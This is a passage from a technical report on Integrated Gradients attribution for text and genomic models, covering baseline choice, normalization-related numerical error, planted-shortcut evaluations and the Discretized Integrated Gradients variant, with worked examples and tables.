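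The norm also depends on the coordinate axes of the embedding, which are arbitrary. Suppose a token's embedding changes by (1, 1) along the path and the average gradient is (1, −1). The attributions are 1 and −1, with a norm of 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the change becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −1.41), so both attributions and their norm are 0. The sum of the attributions is 0 before and after the rotation. Two models that differ only by such a rotation give the same output for every text, so the norm violates implementation invariance here, but the sum does not.

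### How the libraries do it

Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on film reviews, uses a version of IG applied at a chosen layer. The user passes in the token IDs of the review and of a baseline text made of padding tokens. Captum interpolates between the embeddings of the two texts in 500 steps, and the tutorial then sums the attributions over the embedding dimensions. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies the same version of IG to Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

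Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, lets users choose the layer for computing gradients. If they don't choose one, Alibi differentiates with respect to the raw input, so Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* recommends selecting the embedding layer for text. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* does this for two sentiment classifiers.

PyHealth handles diagnosis codes and laboratory values differently, since a patient record may contain both. It embeds the codes before interpolating, then sums the attributions over the embedding dimensions. It interpolates the laboratory values directly, so each value gets its own attribution.

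The choice of layer matters because "embeddings" can mean more than the lookup table. *interpret flair*, a notebook that applies Captum to a multilingual RoBERTa model, prints the model's structure, which shows an embeddings module containing the word table, a table of position vectors and a normalization layer. A path can start at the word table, before normalization, or at the module's output, after it. Both paths satisfy completeness, but they can divide the total attribution differently because normalization is not linear.

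Many examples also rescale the scores before displaying them. Captum's film-review tutorial divides each score by the norm of the whole list. For the two tokens above, this gives 0.92 and 0.39, which keeps the signs and the ratio but not the total. In the Stanford lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts subtracts the mean score before dividing. The two tokens then get 0.26 and −0.26, so the second appears to lower the output even though it contributed 1.5 out of 5. Anyone interpreting signs or checking completeness should use the unscaled scores.

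### One-hot vectors give the same scores

Another way to make a token continuous is to write it as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Interpolating between the one-hot vectors of two tokens gives the same token scores as interpolating between their embeddings.

Write E_v for the embedding of token v. The lookup multiplies each entry of the one-hot vector by the matching embedding and adds up the results. On the path from a baseline token u to the actual token t, the entry for u is 1 − α, the entry for t is α, and all the others are 0. The lookup therefore returns

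(1 − α)E_u + αE_t = E_u + α(E_t − E_u)

which is exactly the point α on the straight path between the two embeddings. The model sees the same vectors either way.

The attributions match as well. Let ḡ be the average gradient with respect to the embedding. By the chain rule, the average derivative with respect to the one-hot entry for token v is E_v · ḡ. Only two entries change along the path, with t rising by 1 and u falling by 1, so their attributions add up to

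E_t · ḡ − E_u · ḡ = (E_t − E_u) · ḡ

This is the token score from before.

For example, suppose the baseline token in both positions has the embedding (0, 1). In the first position, the average gradient is (1.5, 1). The one-hot entry for the actual token gets 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5, and the entry for the baseline token gets −1, so the score is 2.5. The embedding calculation multiplies the change of (1, 1) by the same gradient and also gives 2.5. The second token scores 1.5, so the total is 4, which is the output of 5 minus the baseline's output of 1.

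The equivalence depends on the embedding lookup being linear, so it fails for a path that starts after a normalization layer. When it holds, the common zero-vector baseline corresponds to replacing the one-hot vector with all zeros, meaning no token at all. Another common baseline, the average embedding, corresponds to an equal share of every token in the vocabulary.

### Choosing a baseline for text

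In the last example, changing the baseline from zero to (0, 1) lowered the first token's score from 3.5 to 2.5 and left the second token's score at 1.5. Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image often used as a baseline for pictures, and each of the usual choices has a weakness.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They concede that it is not a valid input to a text network, unlike a black picture for an image network, but say it works anyway. The scores in their experiments were at least plausible. For a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, IG identified "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer. It also showed that the model wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

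Their defence is weaker for current language models. Most normalize each token's vector before the first attention layer, which largely removes differences in length. That layer then receives almost the same input from a short embedding as from a long one in the same direction, although many models also carry the original vector past the layer.

The padding token fills short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Models usually ignore it in training, so its embedding may have no learned meaning. Hugging Face's code for RoBERTa also gives all padding tokens the same position vector, so a padding baseline at the level of the embeddings module removes the word order as well as the words.

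The unknown token, PyHealth's default for medical codes, stands for a code outside the model's vocabulary, which is different from no code.

The mask token is easier to justify as a baseline in models that learn by filling in hidden words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text. The paper argues that the mask has become a learned sign for missing information, and that ordinary models, which predict a text from left to right, have no such token. It goes too far in calling the whole path a series of states from training. In training, each position holds either the mask or a real token, so only the two ends of the path match such states.

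For left-to-right models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline and calls it neutral. However, a sequence made up only of these tokens is hardly natural text, and the token signals the end of the text to the model.

Software defaults can mislead, because a "zero" baseline can mean either the zero vector or the token with identifier 0. By default, Captum's class for text inputs replaces tokens with the token whose identifier is 0, because this is often the unknown token. It is the unknown token in Llama 2, but it is padding in BERT and the exclamation mark in GPT-2. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) studied several models, including Llama 2 and Phi-2, and used a baseline of zero identifiers for layer conductance, a method related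 to IG. Phi-2 inherits GPT-2's vocabulary, so its baseline would be a sequence of exclamation marks instead of an input that represents the absence of information.

A token scores zero whenever it is the same in the baseline and the text. Users can give the baseline the same start and end markers that the model expects in every text, so that these markers score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in their translation experiment. Potts does the same, as do Aghababaei and colleagues.

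### A numerical problem near the zero vector

Many current models, including the Llama family, normalize with RMSNorm. It divides a vector by its root mean square, or rms, which is the square root of the average of its squared entries. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. On the path from a zero baseline to an embedding e, the vector at point s is s × e, and ignoring learned weights the layer returns

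RMSNorm(s e) = s e / √(s² rms(e)² + ε)

In a hypothetical example with an rms of 1 and ε = 0.000001, the output reaches 71% of its final size at s = 0.001 and 99.5% at s = 0.01. Almost all the change takes place in the first hundredth of the path, but a sum with 50 equal steps takes its first gradient at s = 0.02.

The table shows what IG's sum would give for the change in the layer's output, when the actual change is 1. The middle column uses the points from the first step onwards, as in the 2017 paper's formula. The last column also includes the starting point and averages all the gradients, as PyHealth's code does.

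| Steps | Without the starting point | With the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 | 19.6 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 3.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The starting point causes such a large error because the slope there is 1/√ε, or 1,000. Gauss-Legendre quadrature is much more accurate here, giving about 1.08 with 50 points, because it places its points more densely near the two ends of the path.

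*Spike No More* (2023), a study of unstable training, shows that the slope of RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the size of its input, so the slope becomes very large near zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied LayerNorm, a similar layer that also subtracts the mean. They multiplied each input by its gradient and added up the products. Passing back through the layer shrinks this total to ε/(ε + variance) of its previous value. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, 99.999% of the total disappears. *LibraGrad* (2024) extends this result to IG, proving that for a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the sum through LayerNorm approaches zero as ε does.

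How much this matters in a real model depends on three things. The first is the size of the embeddings. If their rms is 0.02 instead of 1, the change is spread over a stretch of the path fifty times as long, and the 50-step sum without the starting point gives 0.80. The second is whether the model adds position vectors before the first normalization, as BERT and GPT-2 do. If the baseline keeps the position vectors, the input to the normalization never shrinks to zero. The third is whether a connection carries the original embedding past the normalization, since the part of the output that depends on this connection changes more gradually.

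I found no measurement that isolates the effect in a current model. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, IG took about 500 steps to converge on Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and the researchers used 1,000 for Qwen. The baseline for those models was nonzero, though, so their need for many steps must have other causes. Examples in software guides often use far fewer steps. An example for BERT in TextAttack, a library for testing text models, uses only 10. Captum's *Layer Attribution* lists 50 as the default for layer conductance.

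Using more steps does not correct inaccurate gradients. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) computed gradients for the lowest twelve layers of Gemma-4-12B in a common 16-bit number format and compared them with those in 32-bit format. For five prompts with images, the cosine between the two ranged from −0.20 to 0.37, where 1 means the gradients point the same way and about 0 means they are unrelated. The experiment did not involve IG, but a sum of such gradients would be hard to trust. Short text prompts were more stable. When the researchers added tiny random errors, the cosine stayed at 0.95 or more in all 33 runs, although they do not rely on this test because it does not model rounding realistically.

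### Planted shortcuts

A complete set of scores can still highlight the wrong words. To test this, one needs a model whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by planting shortcuts in three collections of texts: short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They inserted invented tokens that determined the label in one of three ways:

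- Single token: the presence of one token sets the label.
- Token in context: the token sets the label only if a second token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens appear, and the one that comes first sets the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate real ones. Earlier research found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", models largely ignore the rest of the text. No single token is enough to convey such a rating.

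The planted examples made each training set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. On new texts with a planted shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without the shortcuts scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones. The researchers measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two tokens in each ranking.

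They list eight configurations of IG, which combine two outputs (the probability of the label, or the score before the model converts it to a probability), two baselines (zero, or the mask token) and two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000). The LSTM has no mask token, so they use the unknown token instead. They also report results for padding. The table gives simple averages of their results over the nine combinations of texts and shortcuts.

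| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IG of the score, zero | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG of the score, mask or unknown | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG of the score, padding | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| IG of the probability, zero | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| IG of the probability, mask or unknown, 100 steps | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| IG of the probability, mask or unknown, 1,000 steps | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
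| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The table has one row for both numbers of steps where the results were the same or nearly the same. A method that works on one type of network may fail on another. On BERT, even the best version of IG did much worse than the length of the gradient, which uses a single gradient calculation and no baseline. On the LSTM, IG was among the best methods and the length of the gradient was the worst in the table.

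The test may account for part of IG's disadvantage. IG's scores have signs, so if the second token of an ordered pair pushes towards the other label, a low score for it is correct. This doesn't explain the single-token results, where IG with a zero baseline ranked the decisive token first in only 29% of cases on short reviews.

Another odd result is that IG with a zero baseline matches gradient × input on BERT to two decimals in all nine combinations, for both outputs and both numbers of steps. Bastings and colleagues conclude that one step from a zero baseline is as good as 1,000, but a nonlinear network would normally produce at least small differences. Normalization may explain the match. If the path shrinks everything that enters BERT's first LayerNorm, including the position vectors, the layer's output barely changes until the path is very close to zero. The gradients along the path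 then all point in the same direction and differ only in length, so IG ranks the tokens exactly as gradient × input does. By the formula of Ali and colleagues, the scores would also be close to zero, and the ranking would depend on tiny remainders. This is only a conjecture, because Bastings and colleagues do not report completeness gaps or say whether the path includes the position vectors.

### Newer tests

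Bastings and colleagues tested two architectures that are now old and trained one model per setting. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on a current large language model, and the newer evidence comes from weaker tests.

Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. They measured how much the rating changed when they removed the highest-scoring words, and again when they kept only those words. Zero, padding and the average embedding performed about equally well in both tests, and the mask token was slightly but consistently worse. In the planted-shortcut test on BERT, the mask had been the best baseline. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither result justifies a general rule.

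The mask did have the smallest completeness gap, with zero close behind and the other two worse. For zero and mask, the gap shrank little after about 300 steps. Using more than 50 steps made almost no difference to the removal tests, so a rough sum can be good enough for ranking words even when the scores don't add up to the change in the model's output. Aghababaei and colleagues chose a zero baseline with 300 steps, partly because the model's output for that baseline was usually closest to zero.

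The researchers also asked three psychologists to judge the highlighted words in 178 texts. The psychologists found that the highlights included most of the words that express agency, but also false alarms in about 20% of the texts. Before showing them the scores, the researchers had set those with the "wrong" sign to zero, grouped words by grammar and hidden everything below average. Agreement with experts also shows only that the highlights are plausible, since a model can reach a sensible rating for reasons an expert would not share.

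Removal tests have their own bias. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* that methods tend to score best when the test matches their own definition of importance. IG with a zero baseline did well when the test replaced embeddings with zeros, but lost its advantage when the test made small changes to the embeddings. In the zero-replacement test, using more points on the path improved IG more on BERT than on an LSTM. Bastings and colleagues, using a different test, found almost no benefit from more points on either network.

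*ICE* (2026) covers seven more recent language models in six languages and compares attribution from gradients with attribution from attention weights. In French, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness on the LFM2 model, and attention scored 59.6%. In German, attention scored slightly higher on Qwen, with 82.7% against 80.4%. The study does not specify that its gradient method is IG, so it provides little evidence about baselines or paths. Nguyen's experiment on OLMoE did use IG from a zero baseline, but beating a random order of removal is much easier than finding a planted word.

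## What the model does between real tokens

The main objection to using IG on discrete inputs is that the scores depend on how the model behaves between the baseline and the text, at points that don't correspond to any real input.

Suppose three sentiment models take the same two inputs. x₁ is 1 if a review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if it contains "good" and 0 otherwise. The models compute x₁x₂, x₁²x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so on every possible review all three models output 1 if both words appear and 0 otherwise. But with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives them different attributions.

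| Model | IG for "not" | IG for "good" | Shapley value of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁²x₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | 100/101 | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row because they depend only on the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where every model gives the same output.

### The monomial rule

The IG values in the table follow from a rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive for monomials, which are products of powers such as F = x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ. Take a baseline of zero. At the input, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is a × x₁ᵃ⁻¹x₂ᵇ. At the point α of the path, both features are α times as large, so this derivative shrinks by the factor αᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹. The integral of that factor from 0 to 1 is 1/(a + b), and therefore

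IG₁ = x₁ × a x₁ᵃ⁻¹x₂ᵇ / (a + b) = a/(a + b) × F(x)

Similarly, x₂ gets the share b/(a + b). For any number of features, each feature's share of the output is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

The third model shows why the exponent matters. Halfway along the path, its output is practically zero, and nearly all of the rise happens close to the end, where increasing x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by 2.7 while increasing x₂ by 1% raises it by only 1%.

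The disagreement has no upper limit. Consider the model

F = x₁x₂ + c × x₁x₂(x₁ − 1)

The second term is zero on every review, because x₁ is always 0 or 1, so no test on real reviews could reveal it. By the monomial rule, IG is ½ + c/6 for "not" and ½ − c/6 for "good". With c = 600, the attributions are 100.5 and −99.5. They still add up to 1, so the completeness check passes.

This freedom exists only when features interact. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, such as x₁¹⁰⁰ + x₂, IG gives (1, 1) whatever the exponent, because completeness holds for each part of the sum. Similarly, if only one token differs from the baseline, IG attributes the whole change in the output to that token. But language models contain many interactions, and a typical baseline replaces nearly every token.

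### Implementation invariance on discrete inputs

The three sentiment models contradict the claim that IG is implementation invariant only if reviews are the only inputs that count. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) calls two models functionally equivalent if they have the same output for the same input. The three models have the same output for every review, so on reviews alone they compute one function, and IG violates the axiom by giving them different attributions. If the inputs include all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, the models compute three different functions, and IG may treat them differently.

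Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define their models on a continuous range of inputs, so their proof that IG satisfies the axiom is valid. But the guarantee is weaker than a user of text models might expect, because two networks from different training runs could agree on every text ever written and still get different IG scores.

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, acknowledge that attribution in embedding space does not preserve implementation invariance, since equivalent networks can have different embeddings. Token scores stay the same if the embeddings differ only by a rotation, as in the earlier example, or by any other linear change that the next layer undoes. Scores can differ when the relation between the two embedding spaces is nonlinear, as when one model squares a number that the other uses directly.

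### The case for using intermediate points

Defenders of IG can reply that a network is a function on the whole embedding space. The same weights process every vector, whether or not it belongs to a token, so the outputs between tokens may reveal how the network computes its answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take this view of the monomial with exponents 100 and 1, calling the equal split "naive" because the function multiplies one feature a hundred times and the other once. On this view, the three sentiment models reach the same answers in different ways, and an explanation should show the difference.

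The two sides are answering different questions. IG describes how the output builds up as all the embeddings move together from the baseline to the text. This is useful to an engineer who plans to feed the model learned vectors that match no token, or who worries about small disturbances to the embeddings. Someone reading an explanation of a rejected application or a deleted comment usually wants to know how the result depended on the words. Only the model's outputs on texts bear on that, and Shapley values and deletion tests use nothing else. (Their texts can be strange too, with half the words replaced by padding.)

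The defence also assumes that the intermediate outputs reflect something the network does with real texts. With the extra term above, they would reflect a part of the model that contributes nothing to its prediction on any real text. Experiments are needed to find out how much of a trained network is like this.

### How far the path strays from real tokens

Take two embeddings a and b of length r at right angles to each other. This is a reasonable first approximation, because random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The midpoint of the path between them is (a + b)/2, and its squared length is

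(r² + r²)/4 = r²/2

so its length is about 0.71r. The step from a to the midpoint is (b − a)/2, which has the same length. The midpoint is therefore 0.71r from either token and just as far from the zero vector. A third token at right angles to both is 1.22r away, so the midpoint is not close to some other word either. In a text of 20 tokens that all move together, the halfway point is 3.2r from both the text and the baseline.

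A normalization layer can restore the midpoint's length, but the midpoint's direction is still 45 degrees from both tokens. A zero baseline avoids this problem because the path shortens each embedding without changing its direction.

Sanyal and Ren measured the distance from points on IG's path to the nearest word embedding. On short film reviews, the average distance was 0.302 for BERT, 0.344 for DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa, with similar values on two other collections of reviews. (In the example with perpendicular embeddings, the average over the path is 0.35r.) Sanyal and Ren argue that gradients at such points can mislead because the models learned to work with real word embeddings. The distances alone don't show that the gradients mislead, and comparing them between models is risky because embedding lengths differ.

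### How language models respond to blended embeddings

The outputs at such points are often surprisingly orderly. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a prompt with a blend of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". Llama 3's answer to whether the blend was red moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" grew. The model classified every blend as a fruit. Its prediction for the blend's most common colour went from red through green to yellow, and Gemma and Mistral models gave similar results.

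Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation may be that apples and unripe bananas are both often green. Either way, the model does not produce nonsense between these two tokens. But this example moves between two related words in an otherwise normal sentence, while IG usually moves every token at once, often from padding or zeros.

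The green fruit example also shows how IG can pick up behaviour that is absent at both ends of the path. The score for "green" rises and then falls along the path. If only one token moves, the rise and fall largely cancel in its attribution. If several tokens move, IG may attribute most of the rise to one and most of the fall to another.

Other evidence comes from methods that let a model reason with blended tokens. At each step, they feed back an average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by probability, instead of a single token. *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026) tested what happens when the most likely token replaces the blend. In both Qwen2-1.5B and QwQ-32B, the internal vectors stayed very similar on average. This would be expected if that token already had most of the weight, so the result is weak evidence about how models handle an even blend. *CoTS* (2026) warns that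 repeatedly feeding such averages to a model not trained on them can cause drift and unstable or repetitive text. IG doesn't feed outputs back, so errors cannot build up in that way.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact standard. If a blend represents uncertainty about which token is present, the model's prediction should be the weighted average of its predictions for the separate tokens. When several positions are blended, the average covers every combination of their tokens.

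A short calculation connects this standard to IG. Suppose that at the point α of the path, the output equals the average over real combinations in which each position independently holds its actual token with probability α and its baseline token otherwise. The derivative for one position is then the average effect of switching that token. A particular set of s other tokens, out of n − 1, is switched on with probability αˢ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Integrating this over the path gives

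∫₀¹ αˢ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dα = s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!

which is exactly the weight in the Shapley formula. For such a model, IG and baseline Shapley are the same.

The sentiment model x₁x₂ meets the standard. At (½, ½) it outputs ¼, the average of its outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 at the corners. The model x₁²x₂ fails because it outputs ⅛ there. The same test for a language model compares its output partway along the path with its average output on random mixtures of real and baseline tokens. A large gap means the points between tokens are affecting the explanation.

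### A zero baseline in Llama 3.2

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) examined gradients along IG's path in a small Llama 3.2 model, using a zero baseline and a prompt in which the word "Columbia" led the model to predict "liberal". The plain gradient at the input highlighted "Columbia", but IG gave far more weight to the earliest tokens.

Near the baseline, at α of about 0.01, the gradients were large and fell roughly exponentially with position in the text. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of content. Further along, the largest gradients were often on function words such as "and". They conclude that IG "performs poorly for LLMs".

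That is a broad conclusion from one worked example, and their way of scoring tokens may have made IG look worse. They took the norm of each token's attributions instead of the sum. When a path shrinks an embedding towards zero, RMSNorm makes the gradient very large in directions perpendicular to the embedding. This part cancels when the attributions are summed, but it still increases the norm. They also approximated the integral with only 20 points. The experiment does show that the model can behave very differently near a zero baseline than on the text itself.

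### DNA and the gradient that training leaves free

Genomics is a cleaner test because DNA has only four letters and researchers can plant known patterns in artificial sequences. Networks usually receive each position as a one-hot vector with entries for A, C, G and T, so real inputs lie on a *simplex*, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that training does not determine the network's behaviour off this simplex. For example, one could add

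10 × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

to a network's output. The bracket is zero for every DNA sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four partial derivatives at that position rise by 10. Such a component can be left over from the random weights with which training began. In line with this, Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger initial weights led to larger gradients off the simplex.

Their correction removes this component by subtracting the average of the four partial derivatives from each of them:

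corrected gradient = G − mean(G)

If the derivatives are (5, 3, 3, 1), their mean is 3 and the corrected values are (2, 0, 0, −2). Subtracting the mean works because the direction perpendicular to the simplex is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the part of G along that direction has the mean in every entry.

The larger the angle between the gradient and the simplex, the more of the gradient there is to remove. In the example, the angle is 65 degrees. The table gives the share of positions with large angles in a network trained on artificial sequences. For comparison, the last column gives the share for gradients in random directions in four dimensions, which was calculated for this report.

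| Angle above | Share of positions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 5–15% | 6% |
| 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| 30° | 20–40% | 39% |

The gradients point off the simplex about as often as random gradients would. This suggests that the learned function does not largely align with the simplex, contrary to what Majdandzic and colleagues say.

To test the correction, they trained four kinds of network 50 times each to recognize combinations of planted DNA patterns. They used three measures to compare the attributions with the patterns' known locations. The correction consistently improved the attributions from plain gradients, IG and two other gradient methods, with greater improvement at positions with larger angles.

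On real data the correct answer is unknown, so the researchers used the average gradient of 50 networks instead. The correction brought single networks closer to this average. This is weaker evidence, because averaging also cancels random components, including those off the simplex. The researchers acknowledge that the change is sometimes slight and that the correction can't remove other kinds of noise. Methods that change one letter at a time and rerun the network don't need the correction, because every altered sequence is still on the simplex.

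### What the correction changes for IG

The correction's effect on IG depends on the baseline. Suppose the average gradient along the path is (5, 3, 3, 1) and the actual letter is A. If the baseline letter is C, the entry for A rises by 1 and the entry for C falls by 1, so the position's score is 5 − 3 = 2. The corrected gradient gives the same score, 2 − 0 = 2, because the correction subtracts the same constant from both derivatives, and the constant cancels. The same is true for any baseline whose entries add up to 1, such as an equal share of all four letters.

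With the zero baseline that Majdandzic and colleagues used, only the entry for A changes. The score falls from 5 to 2, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness, which requires them to add up to the change in the output. The corrected scores may still indicate the important letters better.

The correction also does not change the path. From a zero baseline, the entries at each position add up to α instead of 1, so Integrated Gradients takes every gradient except the last at a point off the simplex. A baseline of real letters keeps the path on the simplex, but training data exist only at its corners. The sentiment models x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ would therefore still get different attributions after the correction.

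### Unused directions in text and genetic data

With text embeddings, the training data leaves a network's behavior unconstrained in even more directions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) studied a classifier of film reviews that takes 500 words as input, each represented by 64 numbers, for a total of 32,000 numbers. About 6,000 directions contained practically all the variation in the data. Part of the reason is that short reviews are padded with identical vectors.

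In the remaining 26,000 or so directions, the gradient stays close to its random starting value. Each update to a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of an input, so it cannot change the weights in a direction in which no input varies. Melamed and Caruana prove that when two simple two-layer networks are trained on the same data, their gradients in these unused directions are nearly uncorrelated. The typical cosine between them is at most on the order of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of unused directions. For ℓ = 26,000, 1/√ℓ is about 0.006.

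They use this to filter explanations by training several copies of the classifier and selecting words whose gradients are small and agree across copies. On one negative review, the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral, while the filtered list included phrases such as "poor story". They give only a few such examples, so the benefit is hard to judge.

IG is partly protected against these leftover gradients. If the baseline and the text both lie within the directions that the data use, so does the straight path between them, and the leftover gradient adds nothing to the total. It can still move credit from one feature to another, as happens on a kink. For example, if two words always appear together, a leftover gradient of (100, −100) raises one word's score and lowers the other's by the same amount.

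Niwarthana and colleagues give the most direct evidence that the points between real inputs matter. Their networks take genetic variants coded as 0, 1 or 2, for the number of copies a person carries, and look up an embedding for each code. In a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 variants, the average gradient had a length of 2.81 along IG's straight path and 1.12 along a path through real participants' genotypes. The variant rankings from the two paths had a correlation of only 0.41. The explanation therefore depends on the path, though these results don't show which path is better.

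The data were simulated from real human DNA sequences, with 30 planted variants that caused a trait. In one version the variants' effects added up, and in the other they interacted. The scores below are for networks trained on 2,000 simulated people. A perfect ranking of the variants scores 1 and a random one about 0.02.

| Method | Effects add up | Effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| IG, straight path | 0.61 | 0.31 |
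| Changing one variant at a time | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Shapley values, compared with real genotypes | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Interactions made the task harder for every method, but IG lost half its score while the other two lost much less. The monomial rule predicts this pattern, because the model's behaviour between real inputs can change the attributions only when features interact. The simulation comes from researchers who were proposing a rival to IG, and it covers only one type of network, so it needs repeating on text.

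## Paths that stay close to real words

If the points between real tokens distort IG's attributions, one remedy is to choose a path with better points on it. Sanyal and Ren proposed such a method for text, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG). It replaces each word's straight line with a series of hops through neighbouring words in the embedding space. The attribution to coordinate i is

DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

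where xᵏ is the k-th point on the way from the baseline to the text. The formula multiplies each gradient by the step that follows it, so the steps can differ in length and direction. With equal steps along a straight line, it gives ordinary IG. A word's score is again the sum over its coordinates.

### From neighbour to neighbour

DIG searches for points from the real word back towards the baseline, for which Sanyal and Ren use the padding token. It first picks an *anchor*, one of the nearest words in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the anchor so that every coordinate moves in only one direction along the path. For example, a coordinate that is 4 for the word and 0 for the baseline may fall at each hop but never rise. Where a coordinate of the anchor breaks this rule, DIG replaces it with the word's own coordinate moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of points. The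 next search starts from the anchor.

Suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), m is 10 and a neighbour lies at (3, 2.5). DIG keeps the neighbour's first coordinate because 3 is between 0 and 4. The second coordinate, 2.5, is above 2, so DIG replaces it with 2 − 2/10 = 1.8. The path therefore goes through (3, 1.8), which is 0.7 away from the neighbour and is not a word.

There are two ways to pick the anchor. The Greedy search adjusts every neighbour and takes the one that needs the smallest adjustment. The MaxCount search takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

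Neither search can avoid adjustments in a real embedding space. If a neighbour differs from the word in a random direction, about half of its coordinates (384 out of 768) lie on the wrong side. Without adjustments, the points on the path would be at distance zero from the nearest word. With them, the average distance for DistilBERT on short film reviews was 0.229 with Greedy and 0.227 with MaxCount, compared with 0.344 for IG. The adjustments therefore add back about two thirds of the distance that the search for real words was meant to remove.

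### Whether the path must move in one direction

Sanyal and Ren justify the rule by saying that a sum can approximate the integral only on such paths. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that the rule is unnecessary because a sum can count backward steps as negative. For F(x) = x², a path that goes from 0 to 3 and back to 2 gives 9 − 5 = 4, the correct change in the output.

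The rule also prevents some negative attributions. For example, let F = x₁x₂, and let the path raise x₁ from 0 to 2, then raise x₂ from 0 to 1, then lower x₁ to 1. The first step doesn't change F, the second adds 2 and the third subtracts 1. The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, although F never falls when either feature rises. Neither attribution could be negative if the path moved each coordinate in only one direction.

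DIG satisfies completeness in principle, because the proof works for any continuous path along which the model is smooth. In practice, adding points to the path doesn't reduce DIG's completeness error as it does for IG. On DistilBERT, going from 10 to 300 points reduced IG's error from 8.1% to 0.7% but increased DIG's from 2.3% to 11.0%. Extra points make DIG's path longer because it passes through more words, whereas IG's path only becomes denser.

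Sanyal and Ren therefore insert the midpoint between every two successive points. With 30 original points, three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%. But the midpoints again lie between words. Completeness requires a continuous path, and words are isolated points, so a path made only of real words cannot have completeness.

They also list implementation invariance among DIG's properties, but the one-direction rule can break it. The rule applies to each coordinate separately, so it depends on the axes of the embedding space, which are arbitrary. If we rotate the axes in the example by 45 degrees, the word moves to (4.24, −1.41) and the neighbour to (3.89, −0.35). Both of the neighbour's coordinates are now in range, so DIG uses the neighbour without adjustment. Two models that differ only by this rotation give the same output for every text and the same IG token scores, but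 DIG follows a different path for each and can give them different scores.

### Results for DIG

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used three collections, SST-2, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, so there are nine combinations of model and data. Since nobody knows the correct attributions, they ranked the words by score, altered the text and measured the change in the probability of the predicted label:

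- Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the top 20% of words. Higher is better.
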